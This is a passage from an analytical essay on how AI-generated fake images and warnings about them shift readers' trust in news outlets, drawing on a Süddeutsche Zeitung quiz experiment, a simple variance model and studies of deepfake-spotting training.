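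| | Trusted outlet's variance | Rival's variance | Rival ÷ trusted | Weight on the trusted outlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 2 | 2 | 67% |
| After AI, α = 0.25 | 1.5 | 4 | 2.67 | 73% |
| After AI, α = 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| After AI, α = 1 | 3 | 4 | 1.33 | 57% |

If α is 0.25, the reader is right to trust the outlet less than before but rely on it more, because the alternative has got worse faster. In the example of the mayor's resignation, fakes likewise made the trusted outlet's report less convincing, but they reduced the credibility of the anonymous account's video more.

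The trusted outlet's relative advantage grows only if α is below 0.5, which is the outlet's original variance divided by the rival's. If the rival had started with a variance of 10, α would have to be below 0.1. An outlet that is already far more accurate than its competitors therefore has to keep out nearly all the fakes, or AI will narrow the gap.

The ratio also leaves out readers who choose neither outlet. With α at 0.25, both outlets are less accurate than before, and a reader might decide that neither is worth her time. According to Capozza and colleagues, roughly four in ten people in the 2026 Digital News Report said they often or sometimes avoid the news.

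The experiment did not measure α, and the quiz could not change it, only what readers believed. The model therefore fits the results if readers finished the quiz thinking that the newspaper would cope with fakes better than its rivals. There is little sign of this in the trust ratings. Trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell by about as many points as trust in TikTok, although TikTok's rating was already so low that it had little room to fall. Readers may instead have gone back to a source they liked when they felt unsure.

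An outlet can profit from a low α only if readers notice it. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. On average, the choice of picture made little difference to demand for the outlet's newsletter, and people were poor at remembering where the picture had come from, so a newspaper that pays for real photographs may get no credit for them.

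*The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, 2025) presents a different economic model, centred on this difficulty. Readers differ in how well they can tell truthful from untruthful content, and AI can change both that ability and the cost of producing falsehoods. It can also threaten producers' income. The newspaper's readers knew which outlet they trusted and how to find it. If forged pages and misattributed summaries make the trusted outlet harder to recognise, its advantage over rivals may grow in theory without bringing it any more readers.

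### How far the result reaches

Of the people who took the quizzes, 94 per cent already subscribed to the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. The experiment therefore shows that existing customers stayed a little longer, but provides almost no evidence on whether fear of fakes attracts new ones. These customers were also unusually trusting. The geography group rated their trust in the newspaper at 2.91 out of 3 on average, so if they could choose only whole numbers, at least 91 per cent gave it the top rating. The sample included hardly anyone who thinks the newspaper lies.

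The participants also received a warning about fakes, which is different from encountering them in everyday life. They saw three generated pictures in a quiz from a newspaper they liked, and none of the pictures had fooled them about anything important. Readers might react quite differently if they had shared a fabricated photograph of a flood and had to apologise to their friends, or if they had found a fake in the newspaper itself.

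A second trial with the same newspaper could answer some of these doubts. According to its registration, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025) randomly assigned about 150,000 subscribers to three groups of 50,000. One group received an email linking to an article on how to spot deepfake videos, with a quiz that offered advice after each question. Another received an email linking to an ordinary article, and the third received no email. The emails went out between 26 September and 1 October 2025, and the outcomes are visits and subscriptions.

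This design separates the effect of the deepfake article from the effect of hearing from the newspaper at all, and it tests something a publisher might do. But the researchers do not appear to have published any results, more than a year after the trial ended. The registry lists none, and the July 2026 slides do not include the trial.

The delay may mean nothing, since economists often take years to publish. A result of zero would not be decisive either. Suppose a tenth of the people who received the link read the article, and it raised their retention by 1.2 percentage points, as the first quiz seemed to. The average effect across the whole group would be 0.12 points. With 50,000 people in each group and about 4 per cent of them cancelling, chance would typically produce a difference of that size. The trial could detect a strong effect on many readers, but it could easily miss the first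 experiment's effect if most people ignored the email.

Even a clear result would again come only from subscribers. Campante and colleagues say they next want to study how AI misinformation interacts with partisanship, which matters a lot for countries like the United States, where people disagree about which outlets deserve trust.

### What exposure to false news does

*Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust and Fuels Overconfidence* (Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian, 2024) reports two experiments in which 2,735 Americans each rated the accuracy of about 18 true and false headlines. The share of false headlines each person saw was 17, 33, 50, 66 or 83 per cent.

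The more false headlines people saw, the less they trusted the news afterwards. This agrees with the fall in trust at the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, though neither experiment showed people enough fakes for long enough to resemble a real flood of fakes. The researchers also supplied the headlines, so nobody could respond by going to a favourite newspaper. With less trust in "the news", these people might have turned towards particular outlets or away from all of them.

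The title of a 2023 version of the study by Altay and colleagues stressed skepticism, while the published title stresses overconfidence. Both versions report the fall in trust, so it is probably the safer finding. Overconfidence would be worrying, because a reader who thinks she can spot every fake has no reason to check the source. Most people who took the newspaper's quiz, by contrast, failed it and so learned that they could not spot every fake. Visits and retention rose more among those who found the quiz hard. Those readers were not a random group, and the margins of error for retention overlap, but it is at least plausible that people turn to a trusted source when they discover that their own judgement is not good enough.

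Ognyanova, Lazer and colleagues (2020), in *Misinformation in action*, combined repeated surveys with records of what people did online. Exposure to fake news was associated with lower trust in mainstream media among supporters of both parties. Among moderates and conservatives, it was also associated with higher confidence in political institutions, at a time when their side held power. The fake news they read leaned to the right, so its content seems to have mattered as well as its falsity. A site that regularly attacks newspapers can lower trust in them without making anyone afraid of fakes. Since people chose what to read, distrust of newspapers may also have led them to fake news.

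Uncertainty may be a more common harm than being fooled. Capozza and colleagues describe surveys by Angelucci and Prat in which 15,000 Americans saw a true and a made-up version of major political stories. Only 3 per cent confidently chose the made-up version, 47 per cent confidently chose the true one, and the remaining half were unsure. If fakes mostly produce uncertainty, a warning that adds to it could do the same damage.

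### Whether warnings help people tell true from false

In *Echoes of Doubt* (2025), Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues tested a warning about AI fakes on 897 Canadians in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video showing how to use ChatGPT and an image generator to make a fake report that Vladimir Putin had been convicted of war crimes. Another watched a similar video about using the same tools to make art. The rest saw no video. Everyone then judged whether the events in eight news items, four true and four AI-generated, had really happened.

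The disinformation video made people more likely to call both true and false items fake. It raised the odds by 16 per cent, which would turn a 50 per cent chance into about 54 per cent. On a standard measure of the ability to tell true items from false ones, where 0 means no ability, its viewers scored 0.14 and people who saw no video scored 0.12. The art video had a smaller effect that could be due to chance, but the two video groups did not clearly differ. Learning what AI can do may therefore be enough to cause some doubt.

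A warning like this does more harm when most news is true. Suppose a reader sees 95 true items and five false ones, and the video makes her reject an extra 4 per cent of both. She then rejects 19 more true items for every additional false one. In the experiment half the items were false, which makes this harm harder to see.

Many people are already too doubtful. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled earlier experiments, and Tulin and colleagues cite its finding that people recognise false news as false more easily than they recognise true news as true. A politician who wants to dismiss a genuine recording also relies on this kind of general doubt.

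Earlier research on deepfakes had similar findings. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) cites one study in which warnings led people to assume that every video was fake. In another, a warning doubled the share of people who could identify a deepfake, yet almost 80 per cent still could not.

Specific advice seems to work better than a bare warning. In a two-stage experiment on Americans, Huang and Hu (2025), in *A Warning is Not Enough. Teach Me How to Spot Deepfakes*, found that tips on what to look for improved detection. Neither warnings alone nor warnings combined with tips had the same effect. Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu, in *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, found that specific tips worked better than general ones for AI-generated pictures. Training can help professionals too, as *Generative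 AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports.

*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) provides the most useful comparison, because it covers the effect on belief in real pictures and includes a later retest. The 1,200 American participants received one of five kinds of training, or none, and then judged ten generated pictures and five real ones.

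| What participants received | Generated pictures correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.3% |
| Written list of common errors | 68.8% |
| The same list with example pictures | 74.3% |
| A game about spotting errors | 65.7% |
| Practice with feedback | 60.0% |
| Explanation of how AI makes pictures | 64.5% |

Only the two lists made a clear difference. The better one raised accuracy by 13 points without making people noticeably more suspicious of real pictures, whereas earlier sets of tips had often increased that suspicion. So teaching can help people tell real pictures from fakes rather than just making them more doubtful.

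Two weeks later, most of the 13-point gain had gone, and none of the groups did clearly better than people who had received no training. With only about 130 to 140 people left in each group, the study could have missed a small benefit. The advice will also become less useful, because it directed people to visible mistakes, such as impossible shadows or odd anatomy, that developers keep fixing in their image generators. The newspaper's readers, who saw more convincing pictures and had no help, did little better than chance.

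A warning about a particular speaker may work better than one about fakes in general. In two experiments reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk to a chatbot instructed to change their political views. The researchers told some participants beforehand that people can set up such systems to persuade and that the systems may present information selectively. This brief note roughly halved the change in their beliefs without significantly reducing their trust in generative AI as a whole.

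The note correctly described one source's motive, which gave people a reason to discount that source, and it didn't change their opinion of others. This effect is more like reputation than a general alarm. But it doesn't show that people became more discerning, because people who resist a persuasive chatbot may be resisting its accurate arguments as well as its misleading ones.

### Where doubtful readers turn

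A warning about fakes may help or hurt newspapers depending on whom it blames. Thorson (2024), in *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust*, found that most news coverage of misinformation explicitly blames social media. In two experiments, people who read such coverage trusted news on social media less and print news more. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* quiz blamed no one and showed that any picture might be fake, wherever it appeared. Trust then fell for every outlet. Capozza and colleagues treat that fall as harm to outlets that had no part in making the fakes, though the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* seems to have gained more from its readers' behaviour than it lost in their trust ratings.

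A reader who already distrusts newspapers could take the same warning as another reason to avoid them. Rasul (2025) notes in *It's All Fake News* that people turn to alternative channels as they grow more skeptical of news outlets, and links this to a belief that mainstream news is itself misinformation. In the model's terms, such a reader assigns high variance to the newspaper and low variance to a favourite podcaster. Fear of fakes would then increase the podcaster's audience through the same mechanism that may have helped the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*.

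People who misjudge which sources are reliable aren't necessarily devoted to the bad ones. Capozza and colleagues describe a Facebook field experiment by Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman in which users followed pages that were more extreme and less reliable than the mix they said they wanted. Some had never got round to changing what they followed, and many misjudged how reliable their sources were. They chose better sources when the researchers gave them information about reliability. This result is more encouraging than that of the browser extension that put NewsGuard's ratings beside search results, perhaps because the Facebook users had to stop and choose.

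If a woman in Ohio and her neighbour both watched a programme about deepfakes, their reactions might depend on what they already thought of the regional newspaper. She thinks well of it, so she might read it more often. He stopped trusting it when it reported a leak of company documents, and after the programme he would be more likely to wonder whether AI had written them.
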